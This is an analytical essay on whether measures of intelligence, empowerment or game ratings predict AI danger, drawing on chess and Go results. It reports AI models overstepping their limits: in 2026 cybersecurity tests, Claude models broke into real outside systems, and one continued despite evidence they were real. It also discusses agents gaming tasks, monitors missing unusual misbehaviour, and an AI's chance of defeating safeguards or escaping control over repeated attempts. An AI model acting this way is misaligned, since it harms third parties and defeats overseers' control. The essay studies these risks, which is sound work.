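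Such a ranking can place single-minded agents very low, even when they are harmful. *Active Inference* (2026) borrows an example from Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment. A footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but one who wants to score will always shoot at an open goal. Similarly, if an AI system always responded to a situation with the same harmful action, that action would carry no information about what followed, and the system's effective empowerment in that situation would be zero.

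Another approach is to measure people's influence instead of the AI's. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment for a human who shares an environment with a robot, given how the robot behaves. If the robot blocked every door, the human's empowerment would fall. This comes closer to what "human control" means, because it measures what people can still do. But it has the same problem as the wallpaper example, because people who could choose among a thousand trivial settings but could no longer switch the system off would still have many bits of empowerment.

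### The 2026 testing incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

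Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models needed a lot of skill to do what they did, over runs of 10 to 34 hours of active work, but the same skill would have been harmless if the connection had been properly closed. *Active Inference* distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. The misconfiguration raised the models' objective empowerment without anyone noticing, while the prompts described a much more limited environment.

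But access alone wasn't enough to cause a break-in. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic found the fourth in August, in transcripts that this search had missed, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Many of the runs in the first search may never have connected to anything, so these numbers don't give a rate, but the small number of incidents suggests that something besides the opportunity was unusual.

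Part of the danger came from how the models behaved. An internal research model and Claude Mythos 5 were about equally capable, so a capability score would not have distinguished between them. But the research model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, whereas Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that they were. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the research model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in its transcript. A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident provides better evidence. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5. Successors are seldom less capable, so the improvement probably reflects a change in propensity.

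The incidents fit the condition about goals less neatly. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. It did find recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured carrying on, such as dismissing signs that the systems were real. The goal was an ordinary exercise chosen by people, so if "conflicting goals" means a secret ambition, these models did real damage without one. The condition makes more sense if it covers how much harm a system will accept to complete its task. The incidents also weren't strictly a loss of control, since no model tried to stop people from shutting it down.

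### Whether skill brings the rest

A system can also get access without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too. More worryingly, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a case in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Those models got access through their own skill.

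The main objection to treating skill, access and goals as separate conditions is that a sufficiently able system might obtain access for itself. Access would then be partly a result of ability, and a ranking by ability might predict danger after all. Readers of the essay *Where are the red lines for AI* disagreed about whether access should count when people call an AI dangerous. The argument for ignoring it is that access can change overnight while the model stays the same, so it is safer to judge a model by what it could do if connected. That approach is sensible for deciding how carefully to store a model, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular deployment is safe, because it treats an isolated model and a connected one as equally dangerous.

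AI systems may also gain planning ability and strategic awareness as they become more capable. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect this: both properties are useful for many tasks people want AI to do; training a strategic planner may be the most efficient way to get a system that performs those tasks; and the properties may emerge as by-products of sophistication even if nobody aims for them. But some tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need either property at current levels of performance. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, lists as a research topic the more general question of whether an agent can be good at predicting economies but not astronomical events, or whether competing self-modifying agents all end up with much the same general intelligence.

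The objection does real damage to one use of the three-condition view, which is to count the conditions as separate layers of protection. Suppose a developer tries to restrict a system's skill, access and goals, and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Now suppose that a system which turns out to be more skilled than expected has a 50% chance of getting around the limits on access, and that one which has done both has a 50% chance of hiding bad goals from its developer. The probability becomes

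0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025,

which is 25 times higher. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error isn't. Anyone who assumes independence will underestimate the risk if skill helps a system defeat the other restrictions.

Skill isn't all that matters, because a system needs some access to get more. If the software around it has no flaws and it can't reach anyone who could change its permissions, it can't use its skill to gain further access. Complete isolation is rare in practice, because a system that affects nothing is useless, and even Scientist AI would influence whoever read its answers. The practical question is therefore how much more access a system can gain, which depends on its skill, its starting access, the quality of the software and the alertness of the staff.

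Strategic skill also doesn't give an AI a reason to use it. The usual argument for linking skill to motive is the instrumental convergence thesis, applied to power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that this thesis contains at least some truth but may have limited predictive use, since it is often unclear which option gives an agent more power. The paper finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

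That exception suggests that how much access and goals matter depends on a system's level of skill. If a system were so capable that almost any connection would let it take over, access would hardly limit it and many different goals would give it a reason to try, so you could judge its danger mostly from its skill. The models in the 2026 incidents were far less capable than that. A correctly configured network would have stopped all four of the incidents Anthropic assessed, and the share of harmful runs in the simulated version fell by more than half from one Mythos model to the next.

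## The view that the risk argument needs no measure of intelligence

Universal intelligence, power and strategic skill are all candidates for what somebody worried about AI should measure, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the worry doesn't depend on measuring anything. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and in its online supplement they respond to readers who doubt that "intelligence" means anything precise.

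### An ability nobody has defined

In a page of the supplement called *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains explains this difference, and they use "intelligence" as a label for it while admitting that nobody understands it well. They expect machines with more of this ability than people to be dangerous whether or not anyone understands it, just as a forest fire burns people who don't know the chemistry of combustion.

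This view is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible because intelligence has no agreed measure. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) satirizes that reasoning by applying it to size. It argues that talk of machines larger than people must be meaningless, because "human-level largeness" could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth times height squared. But a crane is plainly larger than a person, and people can see that they should keep clear of it without first choosing a measure of size.

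But the forest fire example assumes that there is a fire. People know that forest fires kill because they have seen it happen, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue in later chapters that such machines would pursue ends nobody intended, and that they would do better by taking resources people need to survive. These claims don't require a ranking of intelligence, but they do require evidence, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it looks if much of that gap came from accumulated culture.

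In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer no and concede that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. They also lack a formal definition of generality and find this unsatisfying. They claim only that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans could open between humans and machines.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives a working account that divides intelligence into prediction and steering, or bringing about the outcomes you want. It argues that prediction can be scored objectively. Suppose a system thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue, and its score is the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true. Reporting 80% averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while claiming certainty averages 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. Using the logarithm of the probability fixes this. An honest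 80% then averages about −0.50, which is better than the average of about −0.93 for claiming 99%.

Steering can't be scored until somebody chooses a destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally skilled and want opposite things.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary, because it depends on how someone weights the tasks. They expect AI to remain "strange", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. That makes it risky to infer that a system brilliant at chemistry would also be good at deceiving people. It is just as risky to be reassured by an AI's silly mistakes, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel think even a system of outstanding general intelligence would make some.

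### Any capacity that improves itself

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows more exactly how much of the argument survives without a measure of intelligence. He first defends the intelligence explosion on the assumption that such a measure exists. Then he drops the assumption and uses two capacities, G and H. G might be programming ability, and H is anything else people care about, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world. The new argument has two premises:

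1. **Self-amplification.** People can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G.
2. **Correlation.** Any level of H, however high, comes with a high enough level of G.

It follows that G and H will both far exceed human levels unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the systems.

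Suppose people build a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability. By the self-amplification premise, it can build one at least 1.1 times as good as itself, or 1.21 times as good as people. After n generations, ability is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, ability levels off at about 21% above the human level.

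Chalmers calls the claim that gains stay proportionate the most crucial assumption in his original argument. He supports it with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but produced the computer, where the average person would have produced nothing important. One example can't support much, and Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism about such growth.

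In his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on proportionality. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, until there is a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching, and human brains have limits anyway. Someone has to show that AI design is different, though it may well be.

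The correlation premise matters most for human control. Programming ability could explode without endangering human control if H, the ability to resist people who want to shut a system down, didn't rise with it. Chalmers considers it an open question how strong such correlations are, though he suspects that enough of them hold to make an explosion interesting. He also points out that a system with high G needn't have H itself, as long as it can build another system that does. For example, a superb programmer that is bad at deceiving people might still write a program that is good at it.

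However, the correlation premise provides no timetable. It guarantees that some level of G is enough for any given level of H, but the required level of G could be twice the human level or a million times higher.

Chalmers still needs some measurement, because proportions require a scale and not just an order. He notes that if the original argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. Measures of programming ability have the same problem. Scores of 100, 110 and 121 grow by 10% each time, but their base-10 logarithms are 2, 2.04 and 2.08, which grow by about 2%, and by slightly less at each step. Chalmers therefore insists on measures that match people's intuitive judgements of how large the gaps are.

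### Two meanings of intelligence

Chalmers's two premises leave open what the systems would want. The orthogonality thesis usually fills that gap, and Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the resulting argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it like this:

1. **Singularity claim.** Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be beyond human control.
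2. **Orthogonality thesis.** Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. **Conclusion.** Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. In the singularity claim, they take it to mean a greater degree of the general intelligence humans have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. If they are right, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, because the two premises are about different things.

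Müller and Cannon try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because a person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. The singularity claim looks doubtful if the word means instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, for example, is superhuman at Go but poses no threat. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who keeps redefining the problem and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war.

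To become dangerous, an improved AlphaGo would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that it is arbitrary to assume a system could have those thoughts but couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If that is true, a superintelligence could not discover a better goal by reflecting, and it could keep whatever goal it started with. But they say that human extinction would then be a "risk" only by the speaker's own values, and that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended relativism.

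The other repair is to suppose that a system could see that its goal is wrong without being motivated to change it. Müller and Cannon question whether moral insight without motivation is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation would threaten anyone. The second doubt does not address this repair, because a system could have no moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

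Müller and Cannon conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence. They say that they may be wrong about this, and that purely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage. In an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control. Müller and Cannon accepted that the argument might not need the stronger claim that it will.

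### Whether instrumental intelligence is enough

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument. He takes the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it considers preserving ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so the AI reflects on its goal and keeps it.

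In exceptional cases, an AI has reason to change its own goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy a paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offer a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. The paperclip maker would agree because that would lead to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, treat cases like this as counterexamples only to a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weak version, nearly any such combination is possible in at least one environment.

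Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to believe it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go" to the Go player, then the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, is false for it. Greater intelligence would not make the Go player more likely to accept that claim.

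This reply fails if "bad" has an objective meaning that motivates any sufficiently intelligent agent. That would require that objective moral truths exist, that such an agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have stable goals such as maximising paperclips. But he doubts the Tall Order, and as long as it might be false, some risk remains.

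In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the Tall Order wouldn't help much anyway. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% towards the view that sincere moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. Dung reads the second view as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine wrote excellent ethics papers and then killed everyone, a philosopher who held this view would conclude that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says isn't comforting.

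Häggström and Dung have the stronger argument. Working out that you need electricity to win at Go is reasoning about means, even though it goes beyond the game itself, while deciding that Go doesn't matter is a judgement about ends. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary is therefore the ordinary one between means and ends. Current training methods give some support to this distinction. Dung notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward, can make it excellent at pursuing almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that collects points. It is less clear that every reward could also produce broad skill in the real world.

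Instrumental intelligence can support both premises if it is broad enough to include persuasion, engineering and computer security. The argument is then valid, but the singularity claim could still be false. Müller and Cannon are right that skill at Go isn't enough, and even a broadly skilled system might lack the access it needs to escape control.

### Possible danger and particular systems

None of these replies involves a score. To show that some AI system could be dangerous, it is enough to describe one that is far better than people at the relevant tasks and has goals they oppose, and to give reasons to think somebody could build it.

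Deciding which system is dangerous, or when one will be, requires comparisons. A hiker can run from a forest fire without knowing any chemistry, but a fire service choosing which valley to evacuate first needs to know the wind speed and how dry the trees are. If two companies each have a new model and a regulator has time to inspect only one, knowing that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees doesn't help the regulator choose.

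Regulators don't have to measure intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends basing policy on specific capabilities, such as expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, rather than on whether a system has crossed an undefined threshold for AGI. A model that can't fold clothes could still be a national security concern. Even someone who wants to ban superintelligence outright has to say which systems the ban covers. Yudkowsky and Soares's term is a label for an ability nobody understands well, so it can't be used to decide whether a borderline system is covered.

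## Does a higher rank predict who wins a conflict?

Games like chess and Go are the easiest place to test the claim that the more intelligent agent typically wins, because rated players meet and anyone can compare their ratings with the results. Because a chess rating measures only skill at chess, it should predict chess results better than a general intelligence metric would. A regulator inspecting two AI models usually can't check their ranking by having them fight.

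### The Elo formula

Under the Elo formula, a player who is D points behind can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. The player ahead can expect the rest, about 0.76 with a 200-point lead and 0.91 with a 400-point lead. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, often 32, times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 32, a player with a 400-point lead gains about 3 points for winning and loses about 29 for losing.

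Because only the difference between ratings matters, the formula can predict a match between players who have never met. If player A is 200 points ahead of B, and B is 200 ahead of C, then A should score 0.91 against C. This assumes that A usually beats C and that the two gaps add up. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games mostly satisfy the first assumption but not the second, so A might score 0.8 against C, or 0.97. If so, ratings can usually identify the favourite but can't reliably show how big a lead is safe.

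### Circular rankings

Even the order of a ranking can fail to predict who wins. Suppose A beats B in 90% of their games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. Each player wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts 50% for every match, although one player in each pair wins 90% of the time.

A rating also depends on who else is playing. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that an agent's rating goes up if someone adds copies of an opponent it beats. If one copy of B joins the circle and everyone plays everyone equally often, A wins 63% of its games and C wins 37%. Their ratings end up about 144 points apart, which predicts that A will win 70% of its games against C, although it still wins only 10% of them.

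Balduzzi and colleagues examined three Go programs that beat one another in a circle. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network (which judges positions) and the other its policy network (which suggests moves), and the third was an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of their games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of their games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues got all three right by giving each program two extra numbers that describe how its play interacts with other programs' play, but with these numbers the programs no longer form a single ranking.

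How often players beat one another in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, seems to depend on how good they are. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture a game as a spinning top. Better players are higher up, and the width shows how many of these circles there are at each level. The spinning top is widest in the middle, where players have different styles that beat one another. The strongest players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit.

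Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine games. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 computer players that searched ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose. They sorted the players into layers of strength. The layers were largest around the middle and shrank towards the top and bottom. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) between people on a website.

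Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 players. Each player uses its early moves to encode an identity number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a list. No sensible player would do this, so although the proof shows how complicated a game can be, we can learn little from it about real matches.

The spinning top doesn't fit every game. In Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. A good player has to choose unpredictably among many ways of dividing the troops, and the number needed keeps growing with skill. A security team that has to spread its staff over hundreds of computer systems is arguably in a game closer to Blotto than to chess. If so, high skill on both sides wouldn't make the result easier to predict from a ranking.

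### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs purely to beat it.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. An attacking program instead played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's internals. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began winning.

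The first attacker's training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, or without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often discovers the problem one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

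| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

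The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. If its rating came from games against people, the Elo formula would give it almost no chance against KataGo.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

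These results show that sampling ordinary players can miss an opponent that exploits a strong player's weaknesses. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. The results don't refute the spinning-top theory, because it mostly concerns players of similar strength and the circle includes a very weak player.

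### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker was losing every game to a new KataGo network that examined only 32 positions a move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions a move.

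Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this kind of practice and two other defences. New attackers got past all of them:

- **More practice with rings.** A KataGo network from May 2024 had at least twice as much of this training as the one from 2023. A new attacker still won 56% of games against it at 65,536 positions a move. Another attacker beat a slightly earlier network by getting it to give away two stones again and again for no good reason.
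- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo could beat the first eight rounds' attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, won 81% of games at 512 positions a move.
- **A different type of network.** They built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network could. It also fell to ring attacks.

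*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues) reports that, in a 2025 test, a network that mixes the two designs cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, the test used 24 games from Wang and colleagues' original attacker. KataGo had also learned to resist that attacker before new ones beat it, so a better test would use an attacker trained against the mixed network.

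According to KataGo's project updates, the program got its first official transformer networks in July 2026, and its main training run switched to them in late August. They are stronger and more efficient than the old networks, but the earlier transformer was vulnerable too, so the new design alone is little reason to think the weakness has gone. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. However, he considers the issue "still unsolved" as a research problem. There are too many possible combinations to cover with examples, and a network doesn't seem to generalize from a few examples as people do.

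### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating measures average strength, meaning how well a player does against the opponents it meets. Worst-case strength is how well the player does against the opponent it is least able to beat. KataGo's average strength was far above any human's, but its worst-case strength was below that of a beginner who knew to avoid the trap.

A weakness like the ring can help either side when people try to control an AI system. People might find one in a system that outranks them and use it to win. An AI system might also defeat people who outrank it, because a monitor that catches 99% of ordinary misbehaviour could miss one unusual kind every time. A ranking built from ordinary results wouldn't reveal either weakness.

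Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite: Go programs are much better than people, attackers have a limited set of legal moves, and the programs train for conflict from the beginning. Worst-case strength improved with more search and more practice against attacks, since attackers then needed more computing power for each percentage point of success, but it lagged far behind average strength.

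### Skill against extra material

KataGo and its attackers started with equal resources. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the results show how much missing material a lead in skill can make up for. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and each side normally starts with 39.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has versions trained specially for these games. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, reports that one of them beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2 in fast online games, despite starting each game without a knight. Nakamura also played matches with a rook and a queen extra, which Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, describes. Running the Elo formula backwards turns each score into a rating gap:

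| Piece Leela gave up | Type of game | Nakamura's score | Leela's lead after the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | 2 out of 16 | About 340 points |
| Rook | Blitz | 4.5 out of 14 | About 130 points |
| Queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Half the points | None |

The gaps are approximate because the matches were short and Leela ran on better hardware by the rook match. Kaufman says Nakamura expected the rook to matter more than it did.

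Time is also a resource. Grandmaster Liang scored one win, seven draws and six losses against Leela with an extra knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten games with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. In the other four games, Liang won one and drew three. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin then played Leela, also with an extra knight, in eight games at the slow pace of traditional tournaments. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, relays news that Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, so Leela could at best tie the match.

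A little more time isn't always enough for a human to win, even with extra material. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman lost 14 of 18 games with an extra knight, at 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. The handicaps have also grown. In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played slow games against Leela, mostly with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that an extra rook no longer guarantees a master a win, though people had assumed for decades that it did. By March 2026, there was a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

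These results are evidence against the view that the side with more resources is bound to win. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing Leela to people who have that intuition about conflicts with AI. But with enough extra material, even an amateur can beat a superhuman program. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes beating Stockfish, another such program, with an extra queen.

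The amateur, titotal, tried to avoid anything complicated and trade pieces at every opportunity. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. If each side loses its bishops and knights, the score becomes 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Each trade therefore makes titotal's extra material matter more relative to Stockfish's skill.

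Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, used a similar approach against KataGo in July 2026. He had two extra stones and much more thinking time, which Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says were meant to make the chances roughly equal. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't think during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He lost the first game heavily and won the next two, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. In the second game, he chose an opening that quickly filled much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

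Pelrine had beaten an older KataGo while giving it nine stones, even though he is a weaker player than Shin, the best in the world, because he knew one of the program's weaknesses.

Leela's strength at ordinary chess doesn't fully determine how well it plays when it starts with a piece missing. The project credits much of its progress to a network trained for these odds games. Winning from a weaker position is partly a separate skill, and an AI system trying to escape human control would usually start in a weaker position.

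### How conflicts with AI differ from games

The attacker that beat KataGo could only place stones or pass, but an AI agent with access to a computer has other options. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents game their tasks, includes the task of winning at chess or Go against an opponent that is secretly Stockfish or KataGo. The agent can open files and send requests to other software, and the instructions don't explicitly forbid getting help from a game engine. An agent that is weak at chess could try to win another way, and its chess rating would be a poor predictor of whether it succeeds.

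One side may also set the conditions. The organisers of Shin's match chose the handicap and the clock, and people who run an AI system choose its tools, its computing power and when to test it. They can practise against a copy of the system as often as they like, which is how Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness. The system can't copy its overseers, but it might get plenty of practice against security software that thousands of companies use. Practice helps less if the opponent changes, and Wang and colleagues' attackers always trained against a fixed version of KataGo.

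The weaker side's chance of winning also depends on the number of games. Suppose one side has a 200-point lead and there are no draws. It loses a single game 24% of the time but loses a best-of-21 match only about once in 200. If a conflict over control happens only once, the weaker side has a much better chance of winning than it would in a long match.

Repeated attempts can favour the weaker side even more, if a single success is enough. An AI system that is 400 points behind its overseers might have a 9% chance of defeating their safeguards on each attempt. If it or its copies can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

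1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

A competent organisation would presumably fix something after catching the first attempt, so 85% is too high in that case. But the calculation shows why it matters who gets to try again, and no rating includes that information.

Foresight also helps less when small causes have large, unpredictable effects. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* says that a brilliant forecaster would hardly beat an ordinary one in a single attempt to predict the weather a year ahead, because both would need absurdly precise information about the world today. The commenter thinks intelligence might help only on average over a very long time, and so might not decide a single struggle for control of the world. That is too pessimistic about intelligence in general, since much of a conflict could depend on things that are easier to predict,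 such as whether a piece of software has a flaw. But the weather example is a reason to doubt long, intricate plans that need many people to behave exactly as expected.

Some researchers have begun to rate overseers and the AI systems they oversee in simple games, to estimate how often oversight would succeed as the gap between them grows.

People who worry about AI can reply that an open-ended conflict gives the more capable side more advantages than a game does. An AI system could earn money and win people over, so its initial shortage of resources might not last, whereas a chess program that starts without a knight can't buy a replacement or recruit its opponent's pieces. Chess players also know that the game has started and can see the whole board, but people might not notice a conflict with an AI system until late. And if skill matters less after pieces are traded, it should matter more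 in a world with far more possible moves than chess.

This reply is persuasive when people leave a system with many options. It is weaker when they can reduce those options quickly, for example by cutting a network connection, much as a chess player who is ahead reduces an opponent's options by trading queens. The chess player usually gives up nothing by doing this, but a company that disconnects its AI system loses the work the system was doing.

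## Do dangerous abilities rise with general capability?

Testing each new AI model for every dangerous ability is slow. A general capability score would be a useful shortcut if abilities such as hacking, persuasion and deceiving a monitor rose in step with a model's other abilities. On the benchmarks (standard tests) that companies publish, models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. But few of those benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, and the evidence on persuasion, which researchers have studied closely, is mixed.

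### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and suggested that they differ in a single general intelligence. The usual way to study such patterns is factor analysis. Researchers now apply it to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
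2. Rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
4. Find the hidden score, one number per model, that best explains those correlations. This is the first factor. Each benchmark has a loading, which is how closely its results follow the factor.
5. Look at what the first factor leaves unexplained. Keep a second factor only if it explains more than a factor in random numbers usually would.

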